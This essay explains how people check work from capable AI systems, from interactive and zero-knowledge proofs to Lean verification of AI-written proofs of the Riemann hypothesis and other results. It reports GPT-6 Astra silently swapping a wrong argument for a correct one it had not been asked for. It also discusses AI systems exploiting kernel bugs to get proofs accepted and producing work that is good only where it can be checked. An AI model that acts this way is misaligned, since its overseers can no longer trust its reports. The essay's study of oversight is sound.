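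For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the method taught in schools needs a billion multiplications. Each round of the test needs about 3 million, so 20 rounds need about 60 million. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) recounts that Volker Strassen found a faster way to multiply matrices in 1969, which takes about n^2.81 steps instead of n³, and that others kept lowering the exponent. If they had got it down to 2, multiplying large matrices would take little more work than checking the product.

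With ordinary arithmetic, multiplying very large matrices always takes more operations than checking the product with Freivalds's test. OpenAI reduced the exponent for matrix multiplication to 2.25 in October 2026, then proved in November that any method built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. Freivalds's test needs only a fixed multiple of n² operations. People can rarely prove such a gap between producing an answer and checking it, and Bill Gasarch notes in his blog post *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that nobody has yet proved this one for methods that work directly on the zeros and ones inside a computer.

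The one-in-a-million figure requires fewer assumptions than the similar calculations for track records. The checker doesn't have to assume that this multiplication resembles earlier ones, or that whoever supplied the product is honest. Even an opponent who knows exactly how the test works and picks the hardest error to find can't improve his chances unless he can predict the coin tosses.

### Questioning a much stronger prover

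A checker can confirm more answers if she can ask questions. In an **interactive proof**, a **prover** tries to convince a **verifier** that a claim is true. The prover can have unlimited computing power, while the verifier must finish in polynomial time but can make random choices. An honest prover must be able to convince her of a true claim, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing her of a false one. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, the same year László Babai proposed a similar one.

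Graphs provide a simple example. A graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them, like a map of who knows whom. Two graphs are isomorphic if they are the same network with different names on the dots. A list showing which dot corresponds to which is a certificate that two graphs are the same, but it is much less obvious what would certify that they are different. With only 20 dots there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to match them up. Mathematicians have better methods than trying them all, and *Deterministic n^O(log n) Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (2026) gives one whose running time grows only a little faster than polynomial time. But a verifier with a powerful prover to question needs none of this mathematics. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson found a procedure that a child could follow:

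1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She shuffles the names on its dots at random and shows the result to the prover.
3. The prover tells her which graph it came from.
4. She compares his reply with her coin toss.

If the graphs are different, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a strong enough prover can always tell which. If they are the same, a shuffled copy of one looks just like a shuffled copy of the other. Even a prover with unlimited power can then only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row. A blind taste test works the same way for someone who claims to be able to tell two brands of cola apart. The coin toss has to stay secret, because a prover who saw it could pass every time.

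In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions whose answers a verifier can check through an interactive proof, and PSPACE is the class that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP and, most computer scientists believe, much more.

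One PSPACE question is whether the player to move in the board game Hex can force a win. A winning strategy needs a reply to everything the opponent might do, so on a large board it would be too long for anyone to write down or read. Shamir's theorem means a verifier can still become almost certain of the answer in a reasonable time.

She does this by turning the claim into one about polynomials, which are formulas such as 4x + 3. Suppose 4x + 3 is the correct formula at some stage, and a cheating prover gives her 5x + 3 instead. The two agree only when x is 0, so if she picks x at random from a large range, he will almost certainly have to defend a wrong value, and he will need another false formula to do it. Each round removes one variable from the claim, until she can calculate the remaining value herself and will almost certainly catch him.

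The theorem doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture, but it allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no real prover has. An AI system might correctly judge that a Hex position is winning without being able to answer the verifier's questions about polynomials. Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed in 2008 that, for a narrower range of computations, proving the answer takes only moderately more work than finding it.

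### Convinced without learning why

In the graph procedure, the verifier knows the right reply to each question before she asks it. By the end she is convinced that the graphs are different, but she can't name a difference between them. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff called a proof **zero-knowledge** if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. More exactly, she could have made up a realistic record of the whole conversation by herself.

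Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson also found a zero-knowledge proof for the NP problem of colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Suppose the prover has such a colouring and wants to keep it secret. He swaps the three colours at random, so that everything red might become blue, and seals each country's colour in its own envelope. The verifier picks a border, the prover opens the envelopes for the countries on either side, and she checks that the colours are different. They repeat this many times, and he swaps the colours again and seals new envelopes before each round.

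If the map has no valid colouring, at least one border must fail the check. With 100 borders, the verifier has at least a 1% chance of picking a bad one each time, so a cheat will survive 1,400 rounds less than once in a million attempts. If the colouring is valid, she sees only two different colours, chosen at random, in each round. She can't combine what she sees in different rounds, because a country that was red in one round may be green in the next.

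Computer scientists can translate every problem in NP into map colouring, so the same method works for any claim that has a certificate. That includes the claim that a theorem has a formal proof of at most a given length, since a program can check such a proof step by step. (This is why, as Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), P = NP would in theory let people efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof isn't too long.) An AI company could therefore convince a mathematician that it had a proof of a famous conjecture without telling her anything about how the proof works. She would have excellent grounds for believing the conjecture but would understand no better why it is true.

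Computers use cryptography instead of paper envelopes, so this method depends on certain mathematical problems being hard. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, reported in late November that AI had not publicly broken any widely used form of encryption, and quoted Aaronson as "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back major results in cryptography. With some types of digital envelope, a breakthrough could let the verifier look inside, so the proof would still convince her but would no longer keep the secret. With others, it could let the prover change the contents after hearing her question, which would make the proof worthless.

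### Questions with no known certificate

All these methods require an exact claim, but people often ask AI systems for something vaguer. Suppose a city asks for the best possible bus network. Planners can check that the AI's proposal needs no more than 40 buses and that nobody would live more than 500 metres from a stop. They can't check that it is the best until they have decided how much extra waiting time is worth accepting to save money, which is not a mathematical question. Even then, they would need to know that no better network exists, like the driver who wants to know that no shorter route exists.

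The network's long-run effects are even harder to check. Whether it reduces traffic over ten years depends on fuel prices, where people choose to live and what they think of buses. The AI could prove that traffic will fall in a model of the city, but not that the model predicts the real city accurately. To judge that, planners need measurements and a track record, which have the problems described earlier.

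An answer can be correct even if it has no certificate. An experienced doctor may correctly sense that a patient is about to get worse without being able to prove it, and an AI system may be in the same position. Someone who accepts only answers with certificates will avoid many mistakes but will also reject a lot of good advice.

### Is checking usually easier than producing?

Many AI researchers think checking an answer is easier than finding one, and some hope to use this to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of software bugs. People are bad at finding bugs, but if a second AI system points to a possible one, they can tell much more easily whether it is real. Wei observes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that a team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a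 site like Instagram, while anyone can quickly check that the site works.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, disagrees in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. He thinks people get this intuition from problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will halt.

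Critics reply that this compares two different tasks. Turing's theorem is about a method that has to work on every program, whereas a customer who orders a program that halts can refuse any program she is unsure about. She can ask for one without loops, or one that comes with a proof that it halts. Similarly, it is easy to multiply two large primes and hard to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors, but whoever multiplied them can hand over the primes. For any yes-or-no question that someone has a method of answering, checking never has to be harder than answering, because the checker can use the same method.

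These replies deal with the halting example when the supplier wants to help, but a dishonest supplier might look for a program that seems certain to halt and doesn't. Computer security is a better example for Wentworth's side, because someone hiding a flaw needs only one good place to put it, while a reviewer has to search the whole program. Wei is right that anyone can see whether a website works, but that doesn't tell visitors whether it leaks their passwords.

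Leike's suggestion helps with this because a second AI system can search for flaws and people can check what it finds. But after confirming and fixing ten flaws, they still won't know whether there is an eleventh. An input that makes the program go wrong is a certificate that it has a flaw, but there is usually no certificate that a program has no flaws, just as the driver had none that there was no shorter route. Some researchers hope that two AI systems arguing in front of a human judge could do better, an idea partly inspired by interactive proofs.

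Optimists have challenged sceptics to give an example of a flaw that people couldn't recognise even after someone had pointed it out. The challenge is reasonable, but a failure to meet it is weaker evidence against such flaws than it seems, because people can't report a flaw they can't recognise.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that this dispute explains most of the difference between his views and those of Paul Christiano, who is more optimistic about supervising AI. People can safely delegate work to machines if they can usually check it easily. Otherwise, they may get work that is good only in the ways they know how to check. Someone buying a chair can sit on it to see whether it holds her weight, but that won't show whether the glue gives off harmful fumes.

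The market has so far favoured work that is easy to check. Catalini and colleagues note that the first widely used AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds. They expect companies to keep using AI for longer and riskier tasks, even when nobody can afford to check the results, because their competitors will do the same.

When people can't rule out hidden flaws, they can sometimes accept only answers simple enough to check. Many websites let visitors format their posts with only a few simple marks, which a program can check completely, because it is hard to tell whether other web code is harmless. Someone who commissions software from an AI could likewise require a programming style simple enough to check. She would have to reject some safe programs, and the ones she accepted might be slower or do less.

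## How can a machine-checked proof be accepted when nobody has read it?

In a **formal proof**, every step follows fixed rules of logic, so a program can check the whole proof without any insight. Similarly, someone who knows the rules of chess can check that every move in a recorded game was legal without knowing why the players made it. Most recent AI-generated formal proofs are in **Lean**, a programming language and proof assistant that the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. A small program inside Lean, called the **kernel**, accepts or rejects each step by the same rules, whether the step came from a mathematician, an AI system or a guess.

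People used to write machine-checked proofs by hand. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI agents had written 13 million lines in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Reading those lines at one per second, day and night, would take five months.

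### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers get rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula predicts fairly accurately how many there are below any given number. For a trillion, it gives 37,607,950,281. The true count is 37,607,912,018, so the formula is off by 38,263. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the error stays small however large the number is. If the hypothesis is true, the error for a trillion is at most about 1.1 million, and this limit grows only a little faster than the square root of the number.

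Riemann's own statement is about the zeta function, which turns one complex number into another. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so it can be plotted as a point on a graph. The zeta function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The hypothesis is that all its other zeros lie on the straight line where the real part is 1/2.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the release as 17 million lines of Lean, including about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with no comments. It came with no paper, only a four-page note in which Alpöge credited the decisive idea to Claude and admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Alpöge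 wrote that a version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. The real length was about 60,000 pages, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called the larger figure a joke.

The note persuaded nobody by itself. One expert told Quanta Magazine, for its column *Transformation*, that it read as if an insane person had written it, and that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." The announcement also came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, normally a reason for caution. But on 21 November the maintainers of Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), saying they had "full confidence" that it was correct.

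Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis on the day of Alpöge's release. Alessandro Masullo had written the draft without AI, and another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Months of expert reading had not settled whether the draft was correct, although programs had needed only a day to settle that question for 17 million lines of code.

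### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had explained on his blog Xena how to judge a claim that a proof "is checked in Lean". In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) he tells readers to ask four questions, particularly if an AI wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people care about?
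2. Does the code compile, meaning that Lean can process all of it without an error?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

A **formal statement** is the exact claim, in a formal language, that a formal proof establishes. Alpöge didn't have to write one for the Riemann hypothesis because it was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics with more than 700 contributors, nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Mathlib's version is one line of code, which means that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a trivial zero, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there in ordinary mathematics, but Lean requires every function to return a value for every input.

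This line is only as reliable as the definition of the zeta function it uses, which depends on definitions of complex numbers, infinite sums and much else. Experts in Lean and number theory have vetted these. Mathlib also contains proofs that its zeta function equals the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so a reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to follow how Mathlib constructs the function.

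Someone who suspects a mistake in Mathlib's zeta function can instead read a much simpler statement that doesn't use it. In 1984 the mathematician Guy Robin showed that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about divisors: for every whole number *n* above 5,040, the sum of its divisors is less than about 1.781 × *n* × ln(ln *n*). For 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,877. For 5,040 itself, they add up to 19,344, just over the limit of about 19,237. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with earlier formal work to prove Robin's inequality in Lean.

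Dozens of people soon answered the second question by compiling the code. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, documents a run at MIT in which all 175,187 modules, or files of code, compiled without an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Compiling can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer quickly ran out of memory, and he refused to make any claim about the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also isolated the code from his other files, because Lean code can run programs while it compiles, and an AI-written program might delete something.

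The third question is necessary because code can compile without proving the theorem it appears to prove. An author could define a function that is always 1, call it the zeta function, and "prove" the hypothesis, since that function has no zeros. The author could also assume the conclusion by using an added axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. To rule out the first trick, the Lean community wrote a separate file containing the statement and importing only Mathlib. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement. To rule out the second, Sutherland listed the axioms behind the main theorems and found only the three that mathematicians routinely use in Lean.

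For the fourth question, checkers exported the proof, turning it into a plain list of definitions and logical steps. The export is 61.6 gigabytes long, or 7.7 when compressed. Because it is data and not a program, it can't interfere with the computer that checks it. Several kernels then went through the proof:

| Kernel | Background | Result |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | Lean's official kernel, run separately from the rest of Lean | Accepted all 175,187 modules, one at a time |
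| nanoda | Written independently in the programming language Rust | Accepted the full export in 27 min 42 s on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche | Written in Lean, with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction | Accepted the full export in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Written in Lean, following the official kernel closely | Accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |

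The certification listed the official kernel among those that had checked the full export, but Maier found that its runs on the export had not finished by the morning of 22 November. These runs can use only one thread and take many hours. The delay matters little, because the official kernel had by then accepted every module separately and other kernels had accepted the full export. Older versions of con-leche and a related kernel, con-ron, could not check the proof because they didn't support one of its data types. Newer versions accepted it.

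So the people who certified the proof only had to be sure of a one-line statement and the Mathlib definitions it uses. Many people had used and checked those definitions before Alpöge's proof existed. The certifiers didn't need to read any of the 819,000 theorems and lemmas or know what they were about. The final theorem would be just as certain if one of those lemmas was badly named, pointless or quite different from what Alpöge intended.

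### Errors in formal statements

Few theorems are so easy to state, and even then a small slip can change the meaning. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a formal version that looks right and compiles but is false, because it covers Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake would do little harm, because a sound kernel won't accept a proof of a false statement. An AI system would fail to prove it, and sooner or later someone would ask why. A mistake that produces a true statement is worse. Tao (2026), in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, describes an inequality that was supposed to contain the term n^(3/2). Lean drops the remainder when it divides natural numbers, so it evaluated 3/2 as 1 and n^(3/2) as *n*. If *n* is 100, that makes the term 100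 instead of 1,000. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, quickly proved the wrong inequality, and the kernel accepted the proof, which was valid. Tao blamed himself for not reviewing the statement carefully enough after GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had drafted it.

Sometimes the Lean code supports a different result from the paper's main theorem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 results with code and estimates that in about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper is meant to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard considers the corollary impressive in itself and notes that OpenAI never promised that the code covered the main theorems. But a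 reader who saw only that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" would probably assume that the code covered its main theorem. Buzzard also found that nobody had yet worked through his four questions for many of the papers, though he had no particular reason to expect failures.

Stating a theorem is much harder when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, as primes are of whole numbers. The classification theorem is that each finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. When the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof of this theorem in October 2026, most of the sporadic groups were not yet in Mathlib. The missing definitions came from Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems had written. Buzzard estimates that someone who wants to know what Axiom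 proved has to understand about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had not met anyone who had carefully checked those of the sporadic groups.

He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof counts as evidence because some mistakes in the statement would make it impossible to prove. Suppose the AI's definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, had described some other group. The real Monster would then be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and a sound kernel would reject any proof of it. But the argument works only for mistakes that make the list too short. If one of the definitions were so loose that every group fitted it, the classification would be easy to prove and worthless. To rule this out, people need to read the definitions, or at least ask for extra proofs, such as a proof that the group called the Monster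 has the right number of elements.

The Hodge conjecture needs even more preparation. When Buzzard wrote, a proposed formal statement of it relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. If an AI system proved that statement tomorrow, programs might check the proof within a day, but people would need much longer to agree on what the system had proved.

### When the formal proof differs from the written one

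Many AI-generated results come with both a paper for people to read and Lean code for a kernel to check. The code may not confirm the paper's argument, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show with a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and a wrong proof that factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When they asked the model to write this argument as a Lean proof, it silently used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the result, which could have led a user to believe wrongly that the original argument was right.

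Bastounis and colleagues trace the problem to the way AI systems usually translate proofs. The system drafts a Lean version and revises it until Lean accepts it, but Lean never compares the result with the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, Lean will reject any faithful translation, so the system can succeed only by finding a different proof.

Their main case is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that, if an outside force acts on the fluid, a smooth flow can "blow up", which means that it stops being smooth after a finite time. It published a paper and a formal proof in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues found two places where they differ:

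- One lemma in the paper limits the size of a solution and its first *m* derivatives (its rates of change) by using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest result in the Lean code needs *m* + 5. The written proof adds up terms that shrink like 1/k³, while the Lean proof makes them shrink like 1/k⁴, and this costs one more derivative.
- The paper limits the effect of pressure near a boundary by using one measure of the velocity. The Lean version also needs a measure of how steeply the velocity changes, and reaches its limit by a different argument.

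Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof shows the theorem to be true, and they make no claim about whether the paper's argument is correct. They conclude that mathematicians should review the paper as they would any other. They also prove that no computer method can faithfully translate every possible mathematical text, and that this is harder than deciding, for every possible program, whether it halts. Like Turing's theorem about halting, this result doesn't show how hard it is to compare one particular paper with its code. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about the first lemma, it described the mismatch in under four minutes, though they still had to confirm it by hand.

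OpenAI does not seem to have replied publicly. Its repository describes the code as formalizing the "results" in its papers, which could mean only the main theorems. In that case there is no mismatch, because a formal proof can reach the same theorem by another route. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) mentions a related argument by Kallel and El Louadi, who studied other AI-written results and found that the statements people have to audit are a small fraction of what the kernel checks. Someone who wants to know only whether a flow can blow up can audit the final statement and ignore the differences. But a mathematician can't rely on the Lean code to use the paper's lemma in other work where the input has only *m* + 4 derivatives.

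The differences matter more for explanation than for verification. People read the paper to learn why the theorem is true, and the paper could be wrong about this even though the theorem is certain. Torres observes that Alpöge's release avoided the problem because it had no written proof that could differ from the code.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Everything so far assumes that the kernel makes no mistakes, but in July 2026 a kernel made one. The mistake was discovered through the Collatz conjecture, which is about taking a positive whole number and repeatedly halving it if it is even, or multiplying it by three and adding one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and extensive searches have found no exception.

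On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with the help of AI. The official kernel and a copy of nanoda both accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the official kernel's error to how it processed a certain complicated kind of data type. The kernel dropped part of the type's definition before checking it, so an author could put nonsense in that part and the kernel would not check it.

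This was enough to prove anything. Suppose a kernel accepts both a statement A and its negation. From A, it follows that either A is true or the Collatz conjecture is false. Since the kernel also accepts that A is false, it must accept that the Collatz conjecture is false. The same argument would "prove" that the conjecture is true, or that 2 + 2 = 5.

An independent kernel is supposed to catch such mistakes. Nanoda did check the part that the official kernel skipped, but a different bug made it accept the nonsense in Kumar's proof. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug about a week before the official kernel's bug became known, but the copy that accepted the proof was out of date. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested instead that AI models had recently become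 good enough to find such bugs.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour. No important mathematics is known to have depended on the bug, because people can't trigger it by writing Lean in the usual way. They have to bypass the part of Lean that normally prepares definitions for the kernel, which would have caught the error.

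That is only limited comfort when AI systems write the proofs. Mathematicians had used Lean for years without running into this bug, but a system rewarded for getting proofs past the kernel may try things that no mathematician would. KataGo similarly had weaknesses that almost never came up in ordinary games, but researchers exposed them by training an opponent to look for them. Some of the code in Alpöge's proof also skips Lean's usual preliminary checks, leaving the kernels as the only protection for that code. This is allowed, but it makes agreement between several kernels much more important than for a proof written by hand.

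### Paulson's criticism

Lawrence Paulson, a computer scientist at Cambridge who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's design makes such bugs more likely. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on his blog Machine Logic, he argues that Lean's kernel does too much. Some other proof assistants build complicated data types from a handful of simple principles, one proved step at a time. This is tedious for the software's developers, but a mistake in the complicated part can't lead to a false theorem, because the small kernel still checks every step. Lean instead handles complicated types inside the kernel, which is where the Collatz bug was.

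Paulson also questions the value of storing a whole proof so that a second program can check it. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares this to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that the spare has broken down too. He admits that Isabelle has also had bugs. He recommends that people who care most about avoiding false theorems use systems with smaller kernels, such as HOL Light or Candle, a version of HOL Light that has been proved correct.

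De Moura's account, published two days later, weakens the second criticism. After the Collatz bug became public, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a cybersecurity AI to search the official kernel for more bugs. It found several, and nanoda caught all of them. So a second kernel can provide protection, although in these cases the developers were looking for bugs and nobody had yet published a false theorem.

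Lean4lean shows a limit to that protection, since it had the same bug as the official kernel. Its author had copied the official design for that part. Two kernels help most when their mistakes are unrelated. Paulson's first criticism still seems right, and Lean's developers appear to accept some of it. They are now working on simpler kernels and on proofs that the existing ones are correct.

### Kernels with their own proofs

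Lean began to include kernels of this second kind in October 2026, which de Moura describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Con-leche is the first kernel for Lean that is written in Lean and comes with a proof that it is consistent, meaning it can't accept a contradiction. Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close supervision from Breitner.

The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. A model translates every definition and theorem into a claim about sets, and all of these claims are true. A contradiction can't be true of any sets, so con-leche will never accept one. The proof guards against programming mistakes like those behind the Collatz disproof, including ones nobody has thought of. Running two ordinary kernels catches a mistake only if they don't both make it.

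Despite its extra safety, con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

A proof about a program doesn't cover the machinery that runs it. Con-leche relies on Lean's compiler to translate it into processor instructions, and that compiler could have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. For a false proof to get past both programs, the same kind of error would probably have to occur in two unrelated compilers. Both programs accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

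### What people still have to trust

Even a verified kernel depends on the assumption that set theory is consistent. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this sort can't prove its own consistency, so any such proof has to start from assumptions at least as strong. Few mathematicians worry about this, because ordinary mathematics already relies on set theory. Lean needs somewhat more than the standard axioms, namely the existence of certain extremely large infinite sets. If that assumption turned out to be contradictory, the problem would affect far more than one proof.

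The official kernel also checked con-leche's consistency proof. This is less circular than it looks, because the official kernel has to be right only about this one proof, which other kernels can check as well.

More awkwardly, Claude helped both to find the Riemann proof and to check it. It wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A sceptic could reasonably ask for more evidence if it had all come from these sources. But Chris Bailey wrote nanoda and Mario Carneiro started lean4lean, neither of them for Anthropic, and the official kernel is older than Claude. Dozens of other people also compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Maier reports that Sutherland put the chance of anything "fishy" at "approximately zero", and it is hard to think of a realistic way for all these checks to fail together.

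Proof size may cause more trouble in future. De Moura mentions one Lean project with more than 50 million lines, and proposals for libraries of over a billion. He warns that the current method of exporting proofs and checking them with other kernels won't work at that scale. Until it does, people may have to accept some very large proofs that only one kernel has checked. Relying on a single kernel would have let the Collatz disproof pass even with an up-to-date copy of nanoda available.

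Most people will never run any of these programs and have to rely on those who do. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, argues that accepting a Lean certificate is therefore basically an appeal to authority. He believes theorems that Lean has checked, but says he doesn't *know* they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. Whether or not an unread proof should count as a proof, he is right that most people's belief in this one rests on testimony.

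Hardwig's particle physicists also relied on testimony, but anyone who doubted them would have had to repeat 50 person-years of work. Sutherland has published the exported proof of the Riemann hypothesis with instructions for checking it. A sceptic whose computer has about 50 gigabytes of memory and enough processors can check it with con-leche in under four minutes.

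## What is missing when a result is verified but nobody understands it?

Mathematicians were arguing about this fifty years before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In June 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois announced a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. A computer had spent more than a thousand hours on part of the proof, and nobody could repeat that part by hand.

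Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of these. They drew up a list of 1,834 arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. They then used a computer to show that any map containing one of these arrangements could be turned into a smaller map that also needs five colours. But nothing is smaller than the smallest map, so no map needs five colours. Anyone can follow this outline, but it is not a proof until all 1,834 cases have been checked.

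### Tymoczko's objection

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof has to be convincing, formalizable and *surveyable*, meaning that human mathematicians can go through it and check it. He thought the Appel–Haken proof was not surveyable and had a gap, which Appel and Haken had filled with a well-planned computer experiment. In his view, anyone who called the result a theorem was therefore changing what "proof" means.

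Tymoczko also asked what mathematicians would do if a supercomputer reported a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic, with a proof too long for anyone to follow. They could give up arithmetic or blame the computer. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture was a small version of this problem. The kernel was at fault, but people could identify the fault only after Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to something short.

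Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied in 1980 that surveyability depends on the reader. Students fail to follow many proofs, and nobody rejects the proofs for that reason. Others pointed out that mathematicians have always split proofs into cases, and that Appel and Haken merely had a great many. Teller's reply is the less convincing of the two, because a student who can't follow a proof can usually find a teacher who can, while nobody had followed the computer's cases.

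But an earlier proof of the same theorem was readable and still wrong. Alfred Kempe published the short, widely admired proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later. The most serious known error in the Appel–Haken proof was also in the human part, which filled more than 400 pages of microfiche and had been checked by hand. Ulrich Schmidt, a master's student, found the error in 1981, and Appel and Haken published a correction in 1989.

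Doubts about the theorem faded as people checked it in more ways. Different programs confirmed the computer's cases, and in the 1990s Neil Robertson and three colleagues found a similar proof with only 633 arrangements. In 2005 Georges Gonthier and Benjamin Werner produced a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq, so a sceptic had to trust only Coq's kernel. But these checks did not answer the complaint of the mathematician Ian Stewart, who accepted the theorem but found the proof unsatisfying because it made the answer look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence".

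### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, make a demand similar to Tymoczko's. They argue that proofs are special because they let a mathematician see for herself that a theorem is true. A proof can do this only if it is intelligible, so that she can grasp its ideas, and shareable, so that she can discuss them with others.

Published proofs skip steps and often contain small mistakes, yet mathematicians usually agree about which ones to accept. The standard explanation is that each could, in principle, be expanded into a formal proof. On this view, the formal proof is the ideal and the readable proof approximates it. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to reconsider that ideal. Seventeen million lines of formal proof that nobody has read do not meet their standard.

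The rival view is that a formal check settles whether a theorem is true, and that understanding is a separate good. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft, which appeared on the same day as Alpöge's code, is a useful test of this view because people could understand and share it. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, reports that about ninety people and their AI coding agents translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument depended on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The draft therefore gave people no good reason to believe the hypothesis, even though they could read it. Their excellent reason to believe it came from Alpöge's unreadable code.

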